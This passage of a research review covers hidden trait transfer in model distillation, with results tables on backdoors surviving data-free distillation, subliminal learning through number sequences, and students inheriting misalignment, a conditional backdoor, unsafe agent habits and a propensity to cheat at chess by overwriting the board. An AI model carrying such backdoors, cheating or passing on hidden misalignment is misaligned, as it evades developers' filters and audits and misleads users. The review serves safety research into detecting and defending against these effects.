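| Generator | CIFAR-10 | WRN-40-2, 2.2 million weights | WRN-16-2, 0.7 million weights | 94.7% | 89.7% |
| Adaptive DeepInversion | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | 95.4% | 93.3% |
| DeepInversion | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, new random weights | 77.3% | 73.8% |

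The smallest student in the table scores 91.0% when it trains on the real CIFAR-10 images, about 7 points higher than it scores without them. In all four rows the student had its own starting weights, and in most rows its architecture differed from the teacher's.

DeepInversion's ImageNet pictures show bears, volcanoes and cheeseburgers that a person could recognize. Four other networks assigned 80% to 94% of the pictures to the intended class.

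These accuracies are seven years old and mainly of historical interest. On-policy distillation, a related method, has become more common in language-model development. Tang and colleagues used it in their experiments with text written by the student. A few hundred distinct texts, each reused several times, gave them about 90% of the transfer they got from 20,000.

### Backdoors from poisoned teachers

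A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone has trained into a model. The model classifies pictures normally unless they contain a trigger, such as a small grid in one corner, in which case it outputs the class the attacker chose. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, tested whether a backdoor survives distillation when the student never trains on the poisoned data. They trained ten CIFAR-10 teachers, each with a different trigger in 10% of its training pictures, and distilled each into smaller students. They trained the data-free students with Micaelli and Storkey's method, and the comparison students on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures labelled by the same poisoned teachers. The table shows how often the students put test pictures containing the trigger in the attacker's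 class.

| Trigger | Data-free student | Data-free student with the defence | Student trained on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, grid | 96.9% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Trojan, 3×3 square | 96.8% | 33.3% | 1.7% |
| Trojan, watermark | 93.9% | 22.5% | 11.1% |
| Blend | 74.4% | 23.1% | 4.3% |
| Trojan, 8×8 square | 57.2% | 9.3% | 17.8% |
| BadNets, square | 37.8% | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| Clean-label | 17.5% | 10.2% | 2.1% |
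| Invisible (ℓ₀) | 8.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Invisible (ℓ₂) | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Sig | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Hong and colleagues tried three data-free methods on ten backdoors. Depending on the method, between three and eight of the backdoors passed to the student more than 90% of the time. None passed reliably when the student was trained on clean pictures.

Their explanation for the generator method is that the student does not react to the trigger at first, so it disagrees strongly with the teacher on images that contain it. The generator's training favours images that produce strong disagreement, so the generator can rediscover the trigger without anyone having supplied it.

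This can't be the whole explanation, because backdoors also passed through inputs made without the teacher. When one of the three methods trained the student on patches cut from a single large image, the watermark backdoor worked 100% of the time and the grid backdoor 99.6%. Hong and colleagues conclude that the teacher's soft labels can carry a backdoor even when the inputs contain no trigger. The watermark result is weaker evidence for this, because that trigger resembles random noise and, as they point out, some of the augmented patches may have approximated it.

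It is hard to predict which backdoors will pass from teacher to student. Hong and colleagues suggest that triggers spread over the whole picture tend to fail, but the watermark, which they describe as distributed, passed easily. The teacher's architecture also matters. When they replaced the 16-layer teacher with a 40-layer one, the grid backdoor's success rate in the student fell from 96.9% to 4.6%.

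Their defence has two parts. The "shuffling vaccine" randomly reorders the channels in the teacher's last few layers. This usually changes ordinary predictions, which depend on many channels, but a backdoor often survives because it depends on only a few. If the shuffled teacher still gives nearly the same answer as the original, the input is suspicious, and the method steers the generator away from it or gives it less weight in training. Late in training, "self-retrospection" searches for a single perturbation that changes the student's answers on most inputs, much like a universal perturbation, and trains the student to ignore it. For the watermark trigger, an unselected shuffle alone reduced the success rate from 93.9% to 57.0%, self-retrospection alone reduced it to 44.1%, and the two together reduced it to 22.5%.

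The defence lowered the students' average accuracy on clean pictures from about 78% to 72%. A developer who doesn't know whether a teacher is poisoned has to accept this loss either way. With the ℓ₂-invisible trigger, the student lost 11 points with no benefit, because that trigger had not passed to the student even without the defence. Both parts of the defence look for triggers, so they would probably miss a trait that the teacher shows all the time.

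### Learning digits from noise

In all these experiments the student was trained to match the teacher's class outputs, so it is not very surprising that it learned about the classes. Micaelli and Storkey mention that a simple student reached 90% accuracy on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, after being trained to match a teacher's outputs on random noise. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues devised a stranger version of this experiment, in which the student is trained on neither the original data nor the teacher's class outputs.

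In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated a digit-classification experiment 100 times. Their network had ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on real digits, with a loss that depended only on the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of pure noise. It then classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55.3%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Accuracy in individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

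The extra outputs carry information because they share the network's earlier layers with the digit outputs. When the teacher learns digits, those layers change, and so do the extra outputs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a smaller network, where the student reached 75.2%. Freezing the output layer and training only the shared layer lowered this slightly, to 73.1%. Freezing the shared layer left the student at 8.4%, the same as with no training.

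Li and colleagues' student scored 9.5% when its starting weights differed from the teacher's. In data-free distillation, by contrast, students with unrelated weights do well. A digit output means the same thing in every network, because training gives it that meaning. An extra output is a random combination of the features in the layer below, and a network with different random weights combines different features. An unrelated student therefore learns almost nothing about digits by matching the extra output's value.

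The mechanism is probably not the one that *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes for language models, in which the student learns to add a roughly constant vector to its activations. In an appendix, Blank and colleagues trained just the digit network's bias terms, which can only add constants, and accuracy stayed close to chance.

### The first-order argument

A short calculation shows why imitation can improve a student at a task that appears nowhere in its data. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and the teacher takes one small gradient step on a loss L, such as its error on digits. Its weights move by

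D = −a ∇L(θ₀), with a > 0.

Let h be the vector of all the outputs the student will match, over all its training inputs, and let J be the Jacobian of h at θ₀, the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The teacher's step changes these outputs by approximately JD. The student minimizes half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. At θ₀ the gradient of that quantity is −JᵀJD, so one step of size b > 0 moves the student by

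Δ = b JᵀJD.

The resulting change in L is, to first order,

∇L(θ₀) · Δ = −(1/a) D · (b JᵀJD) = −(b/a) ‖JD‖².

To first order, the step cannot raise L, because a squared length cannot be negative. It lowers L unless JD is zero, which means that the teacher's step left the matched outputs unchanged.

The student can lower L without moving in the same direction as the teacher. For example, if a network has two weights and one matched output, with a = 0.1, D = (0.1, 0.2) and J = (3, −1), then JD = 0.1 and Δ = b × (0.3, −0.1). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but L still falls by 0.1b.

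The calculation does not depend on what L measures, which could be an error rate on digits or how rarely a model names owls. The inputs matter only through J, so they need not relate to the task. Li and colleagues found that noise images taught their student more than real digits did, while constant images worked poorly or not at all. They argue that noise activates more of the network, so more of the teacher's change shows up in the outputs. The number of matched outputs also limits J. Accuracy rose steeply as Li and colleagues added extra outputs and levelled off somewhere between five and ten.

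The argument fails if the teacher and student start with different weights. The difference between their outputs then mostly reflects their unrelated random weights, and reducing it has no particular connection to the teacher's step.

### What happens over many steps

Real training violates several of these assumptions. A teacher takes hundreds or thousands of steps, so D is a sum of gradients computed at different weights and no longer points exactly along −∇L(θ₀). The student's Jacobian changes as the student learns. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, which can turn the step away from JᵀJD. A weaker conclusion still holds when the teacher trains for many steps. If the outputs change roughly linearly between θ₀ and the teacher's final weights, a plain gradient step from θ₀ does not move the student away from the teacher, because D · JᵀJD = ‖JD‖², which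 is never negative, for any D. But L need not fall at every point on the way to the teacher.

Kitkana and Arora trained a student with Adam and, at each step, compared the gradient of the imitation loss with that of the digit loss. The cosine between the two gradients was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 perpendicular ones. So imitation is almost unrelated to digit learning at any one step, but the slight alignment adds up over roughly 300 steps.

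They then removed the small alignment between the gradients. Whenever the two gradients were aligned, they subtracted the part of the imitation gradient that pointed along the digit gradient. The student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, which is good evidence that the alignment causes the transfer. This method is of limited use as a remedy because it requires knowing which trait to remove. Liminal training doesn't require that knowledge. It keeps the student's outputs close to their original values early on and then gradually relaxes this constraint, but it only reduced accuracy from 55.3% to 49.0%.

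Li and colleagues extended the theory to many steps. They split the change in the student's digit outputs into a part that always helps, a part due to drifting Jacobians, and interference from the teacher's other training examples. They assume, without proof, that the last two are noise that averages out. Their measurements fit this account, but the guarantee still holds only for the single idealized step.

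Transfer can also weaken when the teacher moves too far from the starting point it shares with the student. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) ran the digit experiment with six extra outputs and raised the teacher's learning rate. The student's accuracy rose at first, because the teacher had more to pass on, then fell once the teacher was too far from that starting point for the linear approximation to hold.

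Shared weights are not enough if the matched outputs hardly register the change, which is the case where JD is close to zero. Zhang and Chen trained a network on both digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. A student started from the unpoisoned network and matched only the poisoned teacher's digit outputs on digit pictures. In a very narrow network, the student made the swap 41% as often as the teacher. Wider networks passed on less, and two convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, passed on essentially nothing. (The quantum networks of the title passed on 95%.)

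Language models have a looser requirement for shared initialization, since Tang and colleagues found weak transfer even between separately initialized models. In their comparisons, 47% of runs beat every control when Pythia students had the teacher's random starting weights but saw the pretraining data in a different order, about half the rate for exact copies of the teacher's base model. In OLMo models, a shared random start gave no visible advantage over a shared pretraining corpus. For the first-order argument, "shared initialization" has to mean equal weights when the teacher's trait training begins, which a common random start no longer provides after a long pretraining run. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that some transfer might remain because it depends on teacher and student having common internal structures that link the trait to the outputs. A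 shared initialization is then necessary only if training on similar data does not produce those structures by itself.

### Soft labels and memorized examples

Soft labels can also reveal individual examples that the teacher memorized and the student never saw. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, gave a teacher random points in a plane, each with one of three random labels. There was no pattern to learn, so the teacher had to memorize them. They then trained a student on 60% of the points and tested it on the other 40%. With hard labels, the student scored about 30%, as expected from guessing. With the teacher's soft labels, it scored about 50%.

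A linear model shows how this is possible. Suppose a two-class teacher has 1,600 weights and no bias term. Each soft label gives the teacher's logit for one input, which is a linear equation in those weights. After 1,600 independent examples, the student can solve for every weight and reproduce the teacher's answer to any input, including the memorized examples the developer held back. This does not depend on the starting weights, unlike the transfer in the digit experiment. In networks with a hidden layer, Behrens and Zdeborová found that accuracy jumped suddenly once the student had enough soft labels to determine the teacher.

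They also trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained the teacher on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums and stopped after it had memorized them but before it had learned the general rule. At temperature 10, a student trained on enough of the teacher's soft labels correctly answered all the sums that the teacher had memorized but that were held out of the student's training. On sums outside the teacher's training set, the student did no better than the teacher. At temperature 0.1, where soft labels are almost the same as hard ones, the student's results no longer depended on the teacher, and with enough examples it learned the rule that the teacher had not.

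This weakens the privacy case for distillation somewhat. Even if a developer removes sensitive records from the student's training set, the student may still learn them from a teacher that memorized them and supplies soft labels for the remaining data. Behrens and Zdeborová also found some leakage of this kind in GPT-2, after fine-tuning it on random token sequences with arbitrary labels.

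## Number sequences written by a model with a preference

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known experiment on hidden transfer, in which a student picked up a teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers, without pictures or soft labels. Other groups have since repeated and varied the experiment many times.

### The basic experiment

In most versions, experimenters give a teacher model a system prompt about loving, for example, owls, and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They use a simple rule to delete every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format, then train a fresh copy of the same base model on the rest. They ask this student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings and count how often it names the owl. They also train a control student on numbers that the same model wrote without the owl prompt.

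These numbers are sampled rather than optimized, since no step measures how a list would affect a student. The preference enters the data only because the system prompt slightly changes which number the teacher generates next.

The original experiments relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and a fine-tuning service that is no longer available. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) therefore repeated the work on models that anyone can download. They sampled 30,000 answers from each teacher, kept 10,000, and trained students with LoRA at rank 8. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, they confirmed the general pattern for animals, although students of the elephant, dog and tiger teachers named those animals less often than the control student did. Preferences for politicians transferred more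 strongly than preferences for animals. A student whose teacher preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student.

The same researchers replaced the numbers with chess moves that continued real openings. Preferences still transferred, though usually more weakly. The filter checked only the notation, so it probably let through many illegal moves, which may have added noise. In the number sequences, transfer grew for every animal except the panda as the numbers shrank from three digits to one. The researchers had expected shorter numbers to leave less room for a signal. They suggest that a smaller set of possible tokens concentrates the signal.

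A simple classifier could barely tell the panda teacher's number lists from the control lists. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A stronger classifier might do better, but a person reading the lists would find almost nothing to distinguish the two sets.

Questions that ask for a one-word answer can understate the effect. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a story or everyday advice. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, only about half of the Qwen students' answers about animals were valid one-word answers, down from 99% before training, so the training had changed how the students answered as well as which animal they chose.

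### Related traits, and animals the teacher hates

A student can also acquire something close to the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, prompted teachers with 30 traits from one family, such as colours, and measured how each student's preference changed for all 30. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, they computed

SL(z, z′) = E_q [ log( p_after(z′ | q) / p_before(z′ | q) ) ]

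where q is a question such as "Name your favorite color" and the two probabilities are the student's after and before training. If "green" rises from 10% to 20%, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts the same.

When the teacher preferred emerald, a Qwen student's preference for green rose more than its preference for emerald. Zhao and Zhong repeated the measurement in 30 settings covering five models, several families of traits and several kinds of data. In 678 of the resulting 900 cases, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own.

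Each teacher's trait had 29 competitors, so by chance it would have come first in about 30 of the 900 cases. It came first in 222, which suggests that the signal favours the right trait, but imprecisely. In all 30 settings, the gains on other traits were larger within the teacher's group (the same family of hues, say) than outside it. This may partly explain why the elephant, dog and tiger students named their animals less often, since a gain for one animal has to come at the expense of others.

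The student may not learn whether the teacher liked the animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers prompted to love cats with teachers prompted to hate them. Students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers, compared with 39% for students of the cat-hating teachers and 8% for the original model. Other traits did depend on the teacher's attitude. Students named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and in 3% if the teacher hated it. So the numbers sometimes transmit something closer to a topic than a preference.

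### Misalignment

A liking for owls is harmless. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied misalignment, which they measured as the share of answers that were coherent but unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful. They made each teacher by fine-tuning a well-behaved model on bad answers to one narrow kind of request, such as medical advice. The student began as the original well-behaved model and learned from the teacher on harmless prompts, in one of three ways:

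- In supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on the teacher's answers, after another language model had removed any that looked misaligned.
- In off-policy distillation, the student matched the teacher's full next-token probabilities on the same filtered answers.
- In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers itself, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each token.

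In the on-policy case, the student minimizes

E_{x∼π_s} [ Σᵢ log π_s(xᵢ | x_{<i}) − log π_T(xᵢ | x_{<i}) ]

where π_s and π_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities and x is text that the student wrote. The loss falls when the student writes tokens that the teacher finds likely. No text from the teacher enters the training data at all.

The table gives the share of misaligned answers for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four teachers. The model's rate before training was 6.7%, and the teachers' average was 83.3%.

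| Training method | Trained on general questions | Trained on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The general questions covered 29 topics and asked for the same kinds of help as the test questions, including advice and critique, so some of the transfer in that column may have come from faint misalignment that the filter missed. The maths column is closer to the number experiments, and the effect there is much smaller, even though the students trained on six times as many examples. These figures also compare the students with the model before training. Comparing them with a student taught maths in the same way by an aligned teacher would show how much of the rise was due to the teacher.

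On-policy distillation is hard to make safe by inspecting text. Askin and colleagues screened the students' own answers during training and discarded the 15% to 20% that were misaligned. The students still became just as misaligned as they did without screening.

The researchers also had a Qwen3-14B teacher, misaligned on medical tutoring, supervise a student on answers written by a different model, which was misaligned on sports summaries. The student gave misaligned answers 51.7% of the time, compared with 52.8% when the medical-tutoring teacher wrote the text itself. When the two models swapped roles, the rate was 12.8%. When a student learns from the teacher's probabilities, the teacher largely determines which misbehaviour transfers, and the choice of prompts affects how much of it transfers.

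*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In that study, a student inherited its teacher's preference for an unsafe action from records of safe tasks, after keyword filters had removed explicit references to that action. A keyword filter gives a weaker guarantee than a rule that admits only numbers, because ordinary records of an agent's work can contain signs of a habit without naming it.

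### A backdoor and cheating at chess

Dubiński and colleagues, whose student models learned letter counting from unrelated answers, also tested whether number sequences could transmit a conditional rule. They fine-tuned teachers to answer in French when a question contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers answered in French for 95.5% of questions with female names. Students trained on the teachers' number sequences did so for 23.5% of these questions, and for none of the questions with a male name or no name. They also answered in French for 20.2% of questions with female names that had not appeared in the teachers' training. Rates for individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

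This set-up was more favourable than the basic experiment. The students matched the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, restricted to those that can occur in a list of numbers. The researchers also kept only the half of the answers most characteristic of the teacher. In a separate run, a student trained on the numbers alone reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. It needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and showed no sign of the backdoor until about 3.4 million.

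Dubiński and colleagues ran a test closer to real misbehaviour, using a chess environment in which a model can beat a strong engine only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. They pushed a teacher towards cheating by adding a vector to its internal activations, and it then won 90.6% of its games. They trained three students on the teacher's probabilities for 100,000 number sequences.

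| Model | Games in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.9% |
| Control students | at most 7.3% |
| Students of the cheating teacher | 58.3% |

The students won 43.2% of their games. Each rate is based on only 64 games per student, but the gap is far too large to be noise. The controls included students of teachers with random vectors added to their activations, so damage to the teacher does not explain the result either. This is perhaps the strongest demonstration so far that numbers can carry a propensity to misbehave, though the students trained on the teacher's probabilities and not just on the printed numbers.

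### From text to images

Hatami and colleagues had vision-language models count shapes and write numbers, and found the largest effect for a preference for pandas. When the teacher always picked its most likely token, the student of the panda-preferring teacher chose the panda in 40.4% of tests, compared with 30.5% for the control student. When the teacher sampled its numbers instead, the difference shrank from 9.9 points to 1.6. Preferences for facial features, such as beards or hats, transferred by 1.3 to 3.5 points, and most of those estimates were compatible with zero.

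The student models in Hatami and colleagues' study also picked up some of the teacher's wording. The researchers asked the models to explain their choices, deleted the animal names, and compared the remaining words. Even when the teacher, student and control all chose the same picture, the student's explanation shared more words with the teacher's than the control's did.

The training data in those experiments included pictures, but Amjith and colleagues trained students on text alone and still found effects on images. Their base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, processes images and text with the same language model. After training on number sequences, 53 of 56 students represented unrelated images as slightly more like the teacher's trait. For animals and colours, the average shift was 5.4%. If the trait is "cat", a shift of 100% would mean that the representation of a cloud picture had moved towards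 "cat" by the full distance between pictures of other animals and real cat pictures.

The image generator Qwen-Image uses the same model to read its prompts, so the researchers could replace that model with a student and leave the rest of the generator unchanged. With a cat student, the prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often (95% interval 3.7 to 14.6). Owls, leopards, lions and tigers gained between 4 and 10 points on their own prompts. Colours and art styles changed by less than one point. A preference can therefore reach a system that never trained on the teacher's data, although the effect is small and the researchers matched the prompts to the animals.

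### Where the effect fails

Few open models acquire a preference reliably when the teacher gets it from a system prompt. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, tested preferences for nine animals on four models. Students based on Qwen2.5-7B showed meaningful transfer, while those based on DeepSeek-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini did not. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma 3, and almost none in Ministral 8B. They suggest that something about Ministral may protect it and that the vulnerability may be avoidable.

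It seems premature to conclude that some models are immune. Morgulis and Hewitt obtained transfer in all four of their models once they gave the teacher its preference through a steering vector instead of a prompt. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* also reports transfer in a Llama model, and adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.3 times as strong in Llama and 1.9 times as strong in Gemma. Zhao and Zhong found their clusters of related traits in Llama and Mistral models, where they measured probabilities directly. A model that seems immune may have changed too little for the change to show in its answers.

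Transfer also depends on the trait. In the original experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, preferences for kangaroos and leopards did not transfer. When Feng and colleagues retried both with better-tuned training, the kangaroo preference transferred strongly, but the leopard preference still did not transfer reliably.

Nief and colleagues found that their student's preference for wolves depended on the system prompt, and they traced this dependence to particular tokens. Most of the preference remained when they applied the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and it nearly vanished when they applied the correction everywhere except that word. An auditor who tests a student under the wrong system prompt could easily miss such a preference.

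The effect usually does not occur when the student and teacher have different base models. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student based on Nvidia's Nemotron on answers from their letter-counting Qwen teacher. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although the same model reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly. With enough data, a weak effect may occur. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The student then named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen student trained on the same data named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

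### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Nearly all of these students were trained with LoRA. Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, because transfer was strongest at middling ranks and absent under full fine-tuning. The cat preference peaked at rank 8, and the eagle, owl and wolf preferences peaked at rank 64. If they were right, developers who train every weight would have little reason to worry about the effect.

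Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank, which weakens this argument. In their set-up, a low-rank correction needs a higher learning rate than a high-rank one, so the lowest-rank corrections had barely changed by the end of training. Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U at the shared rate, but when they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as the rank rose to 256.

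Whether the preference transferred at high ranks depended on the amount of data. Only low-rank students acquired the cat preference from 10,000 sequences, but with 500,000, students at every rank acquired it, as did fully fine-tuned students. Owls followed the same pattern. With 250,000 sequences, students at ranks from 2 to 256 named owls in at least 92% of answers, and a fully fine-tuned student reached 86% with a million. The dog preference also needed a million sequences to transfer under full fine-tuning.

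Feng and colleagues trained students for 40 passes over the same 10,000 sequences. The students soon memorized the sequences, and their preference for cats kept rising slowly. At high ranks, however, it stayed below the level reached with two passes over 25,800 distinct sequences.

Experiments also contradict the related claim that transfer requires an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. Feng and colleagues obtained transfer with plain gradient descent from 100,000 different sequences, though not from 10,000 repeated ones. Morgulis and Hewitt had already obtained it from steered teachers, both with plain gradient descent and under full fine-tuning.

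So the effect is not an artefact of LoRA, but Nief and colleagues were right that it depends heavily on the training settings. In their reply, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer, which a developer has no reason to do. When they chose the rate at which the student best predicted new sequences from the teacher, the cat and dolphin preferences still transferred, most strongly at low ranks, but the owl and dog preferences transferred little at any rank. A developer who tunes a model the usual way might therefore avoid some hidden preferences by luck.

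### Regularization makes it stronger

In November 2026, Feng and colleagues reported that regularization, which is any training choice that limits how freely a model can fit its data, made a student more likely to pick up unrelated habits from its teacher. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a fully fine-tuned student named cats in 3% of its answers, while a student with a rank-1 correction named them in 87%. Regularization had seemed a natural defence, since a student that stays close to its starting point should have less opportunity to pick up such habits.

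To check that this was due to regularization and not to something peculiar to LoRA, they left the rank high and added a penalty on the size of the correction. After every training step, they shrank each entry θ of the LoRA matrices by one of two rules:

L2: θ ← (1 − ηλ) θ

L1: θ ← sign(θ) · max(|θ| − ηλ, 0)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the penalty strength. The L2 rule shrinks every entry in proportion to its size. The L1 rule shrinks every entry by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to zero.

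At rank 128, with 10,000 sequences, a student trained without a penalty acquired no preference for cats. A student trained with the L1 penalty named cats in 80% of answers, and one trained with the L2 penalty did so in 78%. A rank-8 student without a penalty named them in 62%. The L2 penalty reduced the rank-128 correction to little more than a single direction per weight matrix, and that direction carried nearly all of the preference.

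The same tendency appeared when the data was ordinary text. In a variant known as phantom transfer, a prompted teacher answers everyday instructions, and filters remove any answer that refers to the teacher's preference. When the teacher preferred Catholicism, an L2 penalty raised transfer from 26% to 52% at rank 256, but only from 14% to 21% under full fine-tuning. This data is not perfectly covert, since about one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A second language model checked a sample of those answers and rejected about half.

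Feng and colleagues think that regularization favours simple solutions and that acquiring a preference is a simple solution. A student can fit the teacher's numbers by memorizing them, which takes a more complicated change as examples are added, or by acquiring the preference that shaped them all, which takes a small change. Low ranks, penalties and additional data all make memorizing harder. This would also explain why different sequences help more than repeated ones.

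If they are right, a more complicated trait should need a higher rank, and some evidence suggests it does. When the researchers repeated the French backdoor experiment, transfer was strongest at ranks 3 to 8 and weaker at ranks 1 and 2. In the digit experiment, where the student learns from a teacher's extra outputs on noise, accuracy rose with rank up to about 16. But the backdoor experiment used only one teacher, whose own correction was rank 8, so the best rank for the student might reflect the teacher's rank rather than the trait's complexity.

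This is a problem for developers because low-rank training, weight penalties and large datasets are all standard practice. Full fine-tuning on a small dataset transferred the preference least in these experiments, but it is expensive and stops helping once the dataset is large enough. Testing a synthetic dataset on one student is also weak evidence of how it will affect a student trained with other settings, because the same 10,000 sequences produced no preference for cats in one rank-128 student and a strong one in another.

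## Steering vectors and the transfer of a preference

Researchers disagree about how lists of numbers from a teacher model that loves owls can make a student model prefer owls. Some attribute the effect to number tokens that happen to be tied to animal names, some to the few positions in a list where the teacher's preference decides the next digit, and some to a vector that the student learns to add to its own activations. Researchers studying such vectors have also produced a stronger form of transfer, in which they optimize the teacher's bias instead of describing it in a prompt.

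### Token entanglement

In 2025 Zur and colleagues proposed that some pairs of tokens are entangled, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. A language model stores an output vector uᵢ for each token i and computes the token's logit as uᵢ · h, where h is the model's final activation. If a fondness for owls shifts h by c · u_owl, the logit of every other token changes by c (uᵢ · u_owl). Qwen2.5-7B has far more tokens than the 3,584 dimensions of its activations, so the output vectors can't all be perpendicular, and some numbers become more likely along with "owl". *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives "087" as an example. On this view, the teacher writes "087" a little too often, and a student that learns to do the same also becomes more likely to answer "owl".

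Schrodi and colleagues tested this by training students only on tokens that were not entangled with the animal. The preference still transferred, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Hadley and Gultepe report that transfer also did not depend on the teacher occasionally sampling an unlikely token. Entanglement may therefore contribute to transfer but is not required for it.

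Blank and colleagues also object that the student never names cats as its least favourite animal, as it should if training had merely made the word "cat" more likely.

### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues themselves attribute the transfer to divergence tokens, the positions in a text where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Morgulis and Hewitt explain that the preceding text usually makes the next token fairly predictable, but at some positions several tokens are about equally plausible, and the system prompt determines which one the teacher chooses. After a comma, for instance, an owl-loving teacher might start the next number with a 7 and a cat-loving one with a 4. A small share of the tokens supplied most of the signal. Nief and colleagues report that the preference did not transfer when Schrodi and colleagues masked the divergence tokens, so that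 the student got no training signal from those positions.

The masking result partly follows from the definition. If an owl-loving and a cat-loving teacher would both have chosen every remaining token, those tokens contain little evidence about which of them wrote the list. But the experiment also suggests that the evidence is concentrated in the masked tokens, and that the tiny differences in probability at all the other positions aren't enough, even together, to transfer a preference.

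The cat preference transferred best when the teacher always chose its most likely token, while the eagle preference transferred better when the teacher sampled at a higher temperature. Nief and colleagues used the same idea to interpret this difference, suggesting that it depends on the teacher's confidence at the divergence tokens. If the teacher is confident there, always choosing the top token puts the signal into every list. If it spreads its probability over several digits, only varied sampling reveals the spread.

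Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, but not why learning to write a 7 should change a student's answer to a question about animals.

### Steering-vector distillation

Blank and colleagues propose an answer based on steering vectors. At each token position, a language model's layers read from and add to a running vector called the residual stream. A steering vector is a fixed vector that experimenters add to this stream to change the model's behaviour, such as making it talk like a pirate. Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that a student trained on the prompted teacher's outputs learns to add a similar vector itself.

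They estimated both vectors by averaging over number requests x:

v_teacher = E_x [ h_base(trait prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x) ]

v_student = E_x [ h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x) ]

Here h is the residual stream at the start of the model's answer. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the student's change in activations became increasingly similar to v_teacher. In a control student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1. The researchers then intervened on each vector in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

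| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove v_teacher from the prompted teacher while it writes numbers | Its student acquires almost none of the preference |
| Steer the teacher with v_teacher and give it no trait prompt | Its student acquires the preference |
| Add v_student to the base model | The base model shows the preference |
| Reset the student's activations along v_student to the base model's values | Over half of the student's preference disappears |

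The results were similar when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased instructions, and when it was fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers instead of prompted. With the fine-tuned teacher, adding v_student to the base model reproduced 58% of the student's preference, and removing the vector from the student eliminated over 80% of it.

Training on the teacher's numbers also pushes the student towards the vector, because the vector makes those numbers easier to predict. The base model's average loss on a cat-loving teacher's numbers was 0.727 per token. Adding v_teacher at half strength lowered the loss to 0.682, a drop about a third as large as the one from restoring the cat prompt.

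This suggests how data with no apparent connection to a preference can carry it. A steering vector for cats makes a model mention cats, which any reader would recognize, but it also makes the model slightly favor certain digits, and which digits depends on the model. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the bias in the digits. A student with the same weights can reproduce that bias by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a model with different weights, the cat vector changes the digits differently, so training on the numbers doesn't teach the model that vector.

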